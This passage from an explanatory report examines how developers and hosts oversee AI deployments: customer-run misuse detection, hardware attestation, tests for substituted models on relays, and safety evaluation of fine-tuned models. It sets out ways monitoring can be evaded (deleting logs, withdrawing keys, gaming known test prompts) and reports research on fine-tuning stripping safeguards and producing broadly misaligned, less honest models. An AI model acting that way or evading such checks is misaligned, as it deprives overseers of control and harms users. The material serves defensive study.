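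Without that information, a developer would have had reason to suspect the whole team, which is a strong argument for involving the customer in the review. But at the criminal security firm, the director decides what counts as authorised and could get every alert dismissed in the same way.

The main protection against such a firm is therefore to keep it out. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the form for requesting access, states that applying doesn't guarantee approval. But Anthropic also runs a programme that gives vetted organisations looser limits on cybersecurity work, and on Bedrock they can join it only with EFS. So some of the customers with the most freedom to use Claude for hacking will also review the alerts about themselves.

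### Why banks want to do the review

Banks had a large part in designing EFS. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic to define what the automated review could access and when a person could read the text. The main reason the banks give for their involvement is confidentiality. In a statement for Anthropic's September announcement, Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." In his view, this lets the bank meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators.

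Anthropic adds that companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats. This is a reasonable answer for a large bank, because its security department is separate from the traders or engineers it monitors and has little reason to protect one of them. Regulators also inspect the bank, which would lose far more from hiding an attack than from reporting one.

A security firm with twelve employees has no such separation. Anthropic consulted mostly large customers that wanted the product, and Help Net Security cautions that they are a self-selected group. Their experience is little evidence of how a small firm would handle an alert that implicated its owner.

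Anthropic could deal with this without changing the technology, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. It could let a small firm hold its own records but require human review by Anthropic. Where confidentiality rules prevented that, the firm could pay an outside reviewer with the right clearance, though a large bank doesn't face this added cost.

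### Disputed alerts

Even honest customers will dismiss many alerts. Snowflake also ran its detector on about 12,000 records of agents' work for its engineers, who served as a control group. The detector flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had terminated a process for everyone who shared a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, in which ordinary software development looked like an attempt to map a network.

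Snowflake now checks about 18,000 such records a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. These figures suggest that a large customer would need staff to handle the alerts, and that some staff might get used to dismissing them. The figures don't measure how accurate OpenAI's or Anthropic's software is.

If a customer dismisses 90 of 100 alerts as false, the developer can't tell whether its software is poor or the customer is careless. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't explain how it would settle such a disagreement, and *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* in The Indian Express noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would handle false alarms either. Anthropic has promised not to train its classifiers on EFS customers' data. So when a customer confirms a false alarm, Anthropic knows that its software made a mistake but doesn't get the example it would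 need to correct it.

Three measures can partly solve this problem. A developer can compare customers in the same business and question any that dismisses far more alerts than the others. It could arrange with a customer to send a few invented attacks through the customer's account, which would test both the software and the people who review its alerts. It can also keep improving its classifiers with records from customers who accept ordinary storage, though attacks on banks may look different from attacks on those customers.

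Disputes burden customers too. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it. He also points out that PSP is not a forensic record and that OpenAI doesn't present it as one. A customer that wants to challenge a suspension will need its own detailed logs, including who sent each request.

### Missing records

A customer that controls the storage and the keys may be able to delete records before the software scans them, or make them unreadable by withdrawing a key. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might do the same, and could also delete the Safety Cases. In the criminal security firm, the director could ask an administrator to do it.

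The company that runs the model processes every request, so it could detect much of this without keeping any text. It could compare the number of requests it handled with the number of records the software found. If it handled 2,000 requests and the software could open only 1,900 records, the customer would have to explain the other 100. It could also keep a hash of each record to detect changes. Neither company's announcement mentions such checks. They would take few resources, and without them, a requirement to keep records for 30 days would depend mostly on trusting the customer.

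Such checks would still come too late if an attack ended before anyone noticed the missing records. In a stricter design, the software would refuse new requests whenever it couldn't reach the storage. This would make deletion much less useful to an attacker, but an ordinary storage failure would also stop a bank from using the model.

### Whether customers can trust the scanner

Customers have to trust software that reads everything they send. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that a developer's systems can read text even when its employees can't, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software used to classify text as unsafe. A law firm that handles hacking cases could reasonably ask whether its clients' evidence would trigger alerts.

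The software will also change. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates as an unsolved problem in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk. An update could improve detection, but it could also change what the software looks for or sends back to the developer. Attestation could let a customer check which version is running, but the customer would still need someone to examine what that version does.

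Keeping records also creates a legal risk. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their text. Under EFS and PSP, the customer would store such text for a time, and neither company had said by September whether someone suing the developer could obtain it.

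## Verifying from outside which model and safeguards a host is running

All the monitoring described so far depends on the host running the right model with its safeguards on. A developer can check this in two ways without logging in to the host's machine. One is attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded. This gives a definite answer about the software, but requires suitable hardware and the host's cooperation. The other is to send the model questions and compare its answers with the genuine model's, which requires only an account but gives probabilistic results.

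### How attestation works

Suppose a developer wants a cloud company to run its model only with particular safety software. The processor sets aside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. As the software loads, the hardware computes a *measurement*, a hash that changes if anyone alters the files.

The hardware then signs a document containing the measurement. NVIDIA fuses the signing key into its Blackwell graphics processors during manufacture and never exposes it to software or the host. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the value it computed from its own copy of the software.

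The attestation document also needs a fresh random number from whoever is checking it, or the host could replay an old document. It must include the key that protects the current connection as well. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that this key ties the attestation to the connection in use. Without it, a host could show a customer a valid attestation from one machine and send the customer's requests to another.

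A matching measurement shows that the expected software is running, but someone still has to check that this software is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that the developer, the host and ideally the customer be able to read the source code. Each should also be able to build the program independently and get an identical file, because if only one party built it, that party could add a way to copy the weights or the prompts.

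An attestation can be accurate even when the operator has a way into the system. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent review of companies that sell attested access to models, found in May 2026 that one group of models on a service called redpill started from a development version of the software. That version contained a script that let the operator log in remotely. The attestation was still accurate because the script was part of the measured software.

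### Releasing the key to the weights

Attestation gives a developer more control if the host can't run the model without it. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer encrypts the weights before delivering them, so the host can store the file but can't use it. Starting the model then takes five steps:

1. The host loads the approved program into the TEE, along with the encrypted weights.
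2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to the developer's key server, inside a signed attestation.
3. The key server checks the signature and the measurement.
4. If both are correct, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this program can open it, and sends it over.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

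If the host had removed a safety classifier from the program, the program's measurement would not match the expected value and the key server would not release the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar design in which the two sides attest to each other before the key is transferred.

The developer also has to decide where to keep the key. The host's key-management service is the most convenient place, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account there could rewrite the access rule and decrypt the weights. A key server on the developer's own machines avoids this, though it is hard to build securely. For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper recommends, following a RAND report, that the key never leave the TEE. It also suggests logging every release and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server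 offline until a machine needs to start. The developer could use the log to see how often the host had started the model, without learning anything about the host's customers.

The program that loads the weights can run many models, so its measurement doesn't identify which one is running. The developer doesn't need the measurement to do this, because the developer's key decrypts only the file the developer encrypted. A customer who wants to know which model answered would need the program to also include a hash of the weights in the signed statement.

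*Confidential Inference Systems* sets out principles for such a system. It doesn't describe how Claude runs on Bedrock or on any other cloud.

### Adding a safety classifier

The measured software can include a safety classifier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an AI agent that chats with people on Telegram. A wrapper program contains the safety check and handles everything going into and out of the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper before the agent's maker loads the agent, so the maker can keep the agent's instructions secret. The signed statement contains a hash of the question and the answer, which lets a user confirm that this answer went through this check.

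The researchers then tested verification by tampering, and it detected every change. They altered a line of the safety check in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the answer itself in another 100.

Running in the TEE made the system about 34% slower on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but the machines compared cost only one cent and 19 cents an hour, so the ratio is a poor guide to the cost of protecting a large model. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed on its own processors, which is the manufacturer's best case.

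Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a check ran as proof of safety. One of the classifiers they used, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Their method also requires the safety check to be open source, so a malicious operator can test attacks against it until one gets through. A developer that supplies a classifier to a host could make this harder by encrypting the classifier's weights too.

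In the experiment, the protected program called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, so the signed statement covered the code that made the call but not the classifier that replied. Whoever ran the classifier could have replaced it with another model. To close this gap, the classifier itself would have to run on attested hardware.

### OpenAI's Private Inference and other designs

OpenAI is using attestation for the opposite purpose, to let customers check the developer. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was trying *Private Inference*. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes how isolated hardware processes customers' prompts so that, in theory, even OpenAI's engineers can't read them. Customers can independently verify the hardware's security. OpenAI lists the product as an alpha and has given no date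 for general release.

According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the technical design, the participating customers or the price when it announced the trial. Without the design, outsiders can't tell which safety software the measurement covers or whether anyone may examine it.

Private Inference is meant to work alongside Private Safety Processing, which scans for misuse. OpenAI began rolling out the scanning system in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). If OpenAI can't read the text, any scanner that needs the text has to run inside the protected hardware or on the customer's side. Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can therefore improve both safety and privacy. Customers can use attestation to check the scanner's version, and OpenAI could use it to confirm that nobody had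 removed the scanner.

*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems in production. But *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for widely available hardware, argues that outsiders can hardly verify Google's system, because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program. It describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a working implementation. *OpenPcc* is promoting an alternative, but its complaint about Google is serious, because if nobody outside Google can inspect the program, a valid signature only confirms that Google is running the program it chose.

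### What attestation leaves unknown

Above all, attestation can't show what anyone is using the model for. If the lawyer's application ran on attested hardware, the measurement would be the same whether the user was summarising a contract or forging one. It would confirm that a classifier was loaded, but the developer would still need that classifier, or someone reading the text, to detect the forgery.

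Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A host can easily run a second copy of a downloadable model without the safeguards, so a customer has to make sure its own connection ends inside the attested machine. If the developer has only ever delivered encrypted weights, the host shouldn't be able to run such a copy.

The expected values can also go out of date. If the developer fixes a flaw in its classifier but leaves the old version's measurement on the approved list, the host can keep running the flawed version and pass every check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists up-to-date expected values among the conditions on which the evidence depends, along with the quality of the hardware and trust in its manufacturer.

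Protected hardware can have weaknesses, and a host has physical access to the machines. If a graphics processor lacks built-in protection, data travels to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the result is not fully secure. Ansari lists subverting attestation among the threats from a hostile deployer. The risk may be acceptable when the host is an established cloud company, whose business depends on customers' trust, but it is much larger when the host is a customer that wants to steal the weights and has the machine in its own building.

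### Benchmark checks

A relay that resells access through pooled accounts is unlikely to offer attestation, and many legitimate hosts don't either. Customers and developers can still test the answers a host returns. The simplest test is a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers.

Suppose the true model gets 90% right and a cheaper substitute gets 80%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest host and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard deviations, and the number of questions needed is

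[(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

Checking a host's model by its test score costs little, but a host can answer most requests with the genuine model and send only the rest to a substitute. If the genuine model scores 90% and the substitute 80%, a host that sends a fifth of requests to the substitute has an expected score of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%.

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Expected score | Questions needed |
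|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 69 |
| Half | 85% | about 250 |
| A fifth | 88% | about 1,470 |
| A tenth | 89% | about 5,730 |

A host that substitutes another model on a fifth of requests instead of all of them gives up four fifths of its savings, but the tester then needs 21 times as many questions to detect the substitution. The table also assumes that the tester already knows the true model's score. If the tester has to measure that too, detecting even complete substitution takes about 157 questions for each model.

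A host can also save money by *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared quantised models with the originals on four benchmarks and found that the scores were generally close. If quantisation lowers a model's score by one percentage point, from 90% to 89%, detecting a complete swap takes the number of questions given in the last row of the table. A host can blame a lower score on its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the answers are, if it keeps that setting secret.

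### Comparing the text of answers

A benchmark records only whether each answer is right, which discards most of the information in it. *Model equality testing* (MET) compares the text of the answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a genuine copy of the model, and calculates how much the two sets differ. The tester then mixes all the answers, splits them at random many times and calculates the difference for each split. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two sets probably came from different models or settings. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed the approach and released a million answers from five models, including quantised versions.

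*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the host's answers among answers that the tester generates with a genuine copy of the model. If the host is running the same model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Answers clustered at one end suggest that the host has substituted a different model.

These tests can detect a change without identifying the replacement. *Fingerprinting* is a way to try to identify it. A tool called LLMmap sends a set of chosen questions, compares the answers with those of models in its library, and reports the closest match and how close it is. If the replacement isn't in the library, the tool can only report a similar model.

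### What an audit of relays found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both LLMmap and MET on relays. They identified 17 relays whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, so those papers' results may depend on models that the researchers never used. Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular relays.

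Of these 24 combinations, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. MET found a significant difference from the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the methods give wrong results by setting up six services of their own, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute.

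| Method | Honest service wrongly flagged | Substitution missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| MET | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 honest combinations would fail by chance, so 11 failures need another explanation. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, and the error rates could be higher for others.

Only four of the 11 failures matched a model from another developer. The other seven matched a different version from the same developer, and in two of these the relay appeared to supply a larger OpenAI model than the customer had paid for. A cheating seller has little reason to do that, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

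Even some of the apparently serious cases are doubtful. On two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet the relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult math exam. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.33% on the same exam. A model that small could hardly have produced the relays' answers, so the relays may have mixed several models or the match may be wrong. The evidence of substitution is stronger for one relay's GPT-4o-mini, which matched Qwen2.5-7B, failed MET on two benchmarks and did much worse on the math exam.

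Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test on all three relays, but its accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Checking only the model's identity would not have revealed this drop, so a fingerprint test needs to be combined with a benchmark.

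Checking safeguards this way is harder still. Under one attack designed to get round refusals, Gemini-2.5-flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 on Google's own service and about 0.67 on the relays. The lower score may reflect poorer answers rather than better safeguards, because the score depends on whether an answer is usable as well as harmful, and a model with less reasoning may have failed to give useful instructions. An outside tester can't tell from the score alone whether requests were blocked, refused or answered poorly.

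The study also found no relationship between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, although with 24 combinations it could have detected only a strong one.

### Developers that test their hosts

Developers of downloadable models have a commercial reason to test hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, therefore released the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It focuses on *tool calls*, the structured messages a model writes to have other software do something, such as run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program sends Moonshot's official prompts to a host and checks whether the model calls tools at the same points as on Moonshot's own service and formats the calls correctly.

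In November 2025, the Kimi K2 Thinking model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's service and 1,703, or 13% fewer, on Fireworks, an independent host. Every call was in the correct format, so a check of formatting alone would have missed the difference. Some variation is normal. For example, the model made 1,984 calls on Moonshot's own Turbo service.

Moonshot has since extended the tests, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They now cover images, programming and AIME 2025, which was chosen because long answers expose memory errors and quantisation damage that short questions miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access so that they can fix problems before a model's release, and it plans to keep a public leaderboard of results. None of this requires a contract with the host, which makes it useful for models that anyone can download.

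But the official prompts come with the testing software, so a dishonest host could learn to recognise them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a host could send such prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute. Moonshot's verifier is therefore better at helping honest hosts find mistakes than at catching dishonest hosts.

### Why an honest host may fail

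Mistakes are common enough to matter. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool calling in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The fix included updating Kimi K2's *chat template*, the file that puts a conversation into the format the model expects. Moonshot supplies this file with the model, so a host could have used the genuine weights, followed the instructions and still failed the test.

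Hosts also choose their own sampling temperature, add standing instructions or penalise repeated words. Different processors round numbers slightly differently. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so one early difference can change the rest of an answer.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much the older tests weaken when they are adjusted to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. Its experiments used Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two downloadable models that many independent hosts offer. With 200 requests per test, the adjusted versions of MET and the rank-based test caught none of the simulated hosts that sent a tenth of their traffic to another model.

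The new method scores each answer separately, using the genuine weights to calculate how surprising the answer would be if that model had written it. An unusual temperature makes all the answers more or less surprising, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the model's norm. The host fails if there are more of these than any legitimate setting would explain.

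The method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of the 16 set-ups tested, it caught at least 69% of simulated hosts that used a substitute model for a tenth of requests. The requests for each test cost less than $0.16, and the test also needed a few minutes on a graphics processor. In one set-up, however, the method never detected the previous version of Qwen, even with 400 requests.

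The method requires the genuine model's weights. Anyone can use it to check a host running an open-weight Qwen model, but only Anthropic, or someone it trusts with the weights, could use it to check Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic could buy access like any other customer and score the answers to its own questions, without seeing anybody else's data. An ordinary customer would have to compare Bedrock's answers with those from Anthropic's own service.

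Statistical tests can't determine how much compression is acceptable. *API-TAIL* treated hosts that stored weights in 8 bits as ordinary and grouped those that used about 4 bits separately, but another tester could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. A developer that cares about the difference should specify the permitted precision in its contract with the host, along with any other settings it doesn't want changed.

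### Why one pass is not enough

Zhang and colleagues report that some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A badge describes the service only at the time of the test, and a relay can change its supplier overnight. Four of the 17 relays in the study had closed by the time the researchers wrote it up.

A host that uses a substitute on one day in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test on a random day, even if the test is always accurate. Its chance of passing ten tests on independently chosen days is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and its chance of passing 30 is about 4%. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests.

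Frequent testing doesn't help if the host can identify the tester, because the host could give the genuine model to developers' or researchers' accounts and a substitute to everyone else. Testers therefore need accounts and questions that look like those of ordinary customers.

The most representative test would use the prompts and answers of real customers. A business that uses a downloadable model can score its own records on its own machines, but a business that uses Claude would have to show its records to Anthropic, which many Bedrock customers are trying to avoid. Attestation on every connection could solve this problem, because the customer's software could refuse to send a prompt to any machine that failed the check.

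## Evaluating models that customers have fine-tuned

The checks on relays and hosts look for any difference from the genuine model. Customers fine-tune a model to change its behavior, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a problem. The developer or host has to find out whether the training also had unintended effects, such as making the model willing to help with a cyberattack.

### From the first upload to release

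Suppose the maker of the lawyer's application has 500 good contract summaries and wants a model that writes in the same style. If the maker uses a hosted fine-tuning service, the host can check the job at every stage.

The host first decides who may fine-tune which model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as generally available for fine-tuning, GPT-5 only in a private preview, and no later OpenAI model. Microsoft lets a company's ordinary users train a model but reserves deployment for a more senior role, so a second person can stop a bad version. That person can also set new versions to go live automatically, in which case nobody at the company has to check them first.

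OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists May 2026 as the month it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers, and 6 January 2027 as the date from which existing customers can't start new jobs. Models they have fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. Some of these customers may move to Microsoft, where OpenAI can't monitor them. Microsoft was advertising that it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o from April 2026.

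The host then screens the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and charges nothing. OpenAI blocks files with too many examples that break its usage policies. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini. The customer said that the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged none of it. The rejection may have been justified, but OpenAI's error message didn't identify the examples to fix.

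The host can also limit the training method. Microsoft uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small set of numbers instead of all the model's weights. Google Cloud lets customers choose the size of this set, called an *adapter*, the number of passes through the data, and the size of each training step (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). A host could cap these settings to keep the new model closer to the original.

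After training, the host tests the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including threats, self-harm instructions and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four types of harm that it looks for in the training data. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds. Microsoft stores only whether the model can be deployed. This protects the customer's privacy, but an auditor couldn't later find out how narrowly a model had passed.

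Other hosts describe less testing. An earlier version of AWS's rules mentioned automated tests that could fail a fine-tuning job if the model's answers broke the developer's terms, and warned that customers might have to pay for the failed job. A newer version doesn't mention fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether AWS still runs these tests. Google's instructions for creating a fine-tuning job include an optional evaluation, but the customer chooses what to measure, and Google's example measures fluency.

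The next step is to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, though neither OpenAI nor Microsoft requires this. OpenAI tells customers to keep some examples out of the training data for the comparison. Microsoft offers a tool that runs both models on the customer's test questions and scores their quality and safety.

Finally, someone has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. If a customer pauses a fine-tuning job on Microsoft's service, Microsoft runs its safety evaluation before making the partly trained model available. Changes that involve no training are easier to miss. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may perform worse if its standing instructions differ from those used in training, so the application's maker should repeat its tests after changing those instructions.

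| Step | On a hosted service | Once the customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who may fine-tune which model | The host approves customers and models | The developer can choose only whom to give the weights |
| Screen the training data | The host can scan every file | The customer decides |
| Limit the method | The host can cap the settings | The customer decides |
| Test before release | The host can block a model that fails | The customer decides |
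| Compare with the original | The host has both models | The customer has both; the developer has only the original |
| Test again after a change | The host can require it for each new job | The developer may never learn of the change |

Demand for the arrangement in the last column is growing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits removing the model's safety measures and requires companies that build products on the model to tell their users about any known material risks. The policy doesn't require these companies to test for risks, so a company that never tests has nothing to disclose. The lab's *Inkling-NVFP4*, a description published with one version of the weights, only recommends that companies evaluate safety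 themselves.

A developer can do some of this work before it releases the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned its model Inkling to find out how dangerous others could make it, and had four outside organisations test the model. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Such a study estimates what a determined fine-tuner could achieve, but it can't predict what a careless one will do by accident.

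### Safety loss after harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) drew attention to such accidents. A policy brief on the research from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then complied with requests for malware and hate speech. Microsoft's guide, by contrast, tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's answers. That may be true of teaching a model a new task, but it is poor guidance on safety.

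Those ten examples could have come from someone who wanted to make the model unsafe, but Qi and colleagues also found that safety could suffer when the data contained nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same with the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The models complied with harmful requests more often after they were trained on school maths problems, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on programming. Adding harmful examples made the problem worse.

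*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also tend to return to what it learned in its original training, which used far more data. If the first explanation is right, fine-tuning on 500 contract summaries could weaken refusals because each summary starts by doing what the user asked. Other research links the weakening to features of the fine-tuning data, such as how closely it resembles the examples used in safety training.

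These results don't show how much safety a current model would lose, because LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and developers may have made safety training more robust since then. But *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), which presents an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs on hosted services, concedes that subtle, unintentional safety loss from harmless data remains a challenge. An auditor that looks for malicious customers may find nothing suspicious in the contract summaries.

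Stanford HAI argued that closed models are much closer in risk to open ones if customers can fine-tune them through an API. The comparison is fair for a service that deploys any fine-tuned model without checks. It is weaker for a host that tests each model, runs a separate filter on its answers and can withdraw it later, because nobody can do these things to a downloaded copy.

### Emergent misalignment

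A model that refuses less often does harm only when someone makes a harmful request. In *emergent misalignment*, by contrast, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects, even when users ask ordinary questions.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they trained models on answers containing insecure code, which has flaws an attacker could exploit. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a downloadable programming model.

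Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither produced the effect. The second result shows that insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. One interpretation is that a model trained to give users bad code without warning learns to act against them more generally, whereas a model that supplies flawed code for a lesson is only doing what the user wants.

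Later experiments produced the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looked for the cause inside a model. A model represents information as long lists of numbers as it processes text, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to particular kinds of behaviour. Fine-tuning made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. That figure fell to 0% when the researchers removed one small group of patterns throughout training, but only to 27.5% when they removed a random group of the same size. Adding the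 first group to a model that had not been fine-tuned also made it broadly misaligned. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened something already present in the model.

It is unclear how often fine-tuning makes real customers' models misbehave outside the task they were trained on, because researchers chose training data that they expected to cause this. Contract summaries seem unlikely to cause it, just as secure code didn't. But a software company that trained a model on its own old programs might unknowingly include many security flaws, and an investment firm's records might contain a lot of bad advice.

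### Why screening the data is not enough

Microsoft's screen for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm is not designed to detect insecure code or risky financial advice. A host could add a detector for each, but would have to anticipate every kind of data that might cause the effect. These detectors would also need to check both the question and the answer, since the same sort of code was harmless when the user had asked for it as teaching material.

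Screening is even less useful when a model refuses less after training on maths problems. Such data contains nothing to remove, and a host that rejected it would have to reject most ordinary business data too.

Restricting customers to certain fine-tuning methods doesn't prevent emergent misalignment either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it has appeared across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows. Such a job would fall below the Commission's compute threshold. The host therefore has to test the finished model, even when the data is clean and the job is small.

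### How many test prompts are enough

Suppose the host sends the application's new model 300 independent test prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The host would need more prompts to establish a smaller upper bound, or to establish the same one if the model failed once.

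| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts needed with no failures | Prompts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

These numbers apply to one kind of failure. To rule out a 1% failure rate in each of OpenAI's 13 categories separately, the host would need 13 × 299 = 3,887 prompts. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would take almost 39,000. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of prompts OpenAI uses, so a customer whose model passes doesn't know which row of the table applies.

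The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive. Suppose one real request in 1,000 concerns suicide, and the model gives dangerous advice in half of those cases. A random sample of 3,000 real requests would contain about three on the subject, and the host would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures. It would then correctly conclude that the overall failure rate was below 0.1% (the true rate is 0.05%), even though a person asking about suicide would face a 50% risk of receiving dangerous advice. A separate test with 300 prompts on suicide would reveal the problem almost immediately.

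Emergent misalignment makes it harder to choose test prompts, because the failures can be far from the subject of the fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some test questions bring it out much more than others, and that the original model's internal activity, before any narrow fine-tuning, can partly predict which ones. A host with access to the weights could use this to pick the prompts most likely to expose failures, which would find problems faster than a random sample. The results would not give an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, so the host would also need to test a random sample.

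Prompts also have to be independent. In the persona experiment, researchers judged 2,100 answers and reported a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6% for the misaligned share. If the answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%. The reported interval is as wide as one from about 170 independent answers, probably because many answers were to related questions or came from the same training run. If answers in a safety test were equally dependent, 3,000 answers without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.2%, not 0.1%.

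### Comparing the new model with the original

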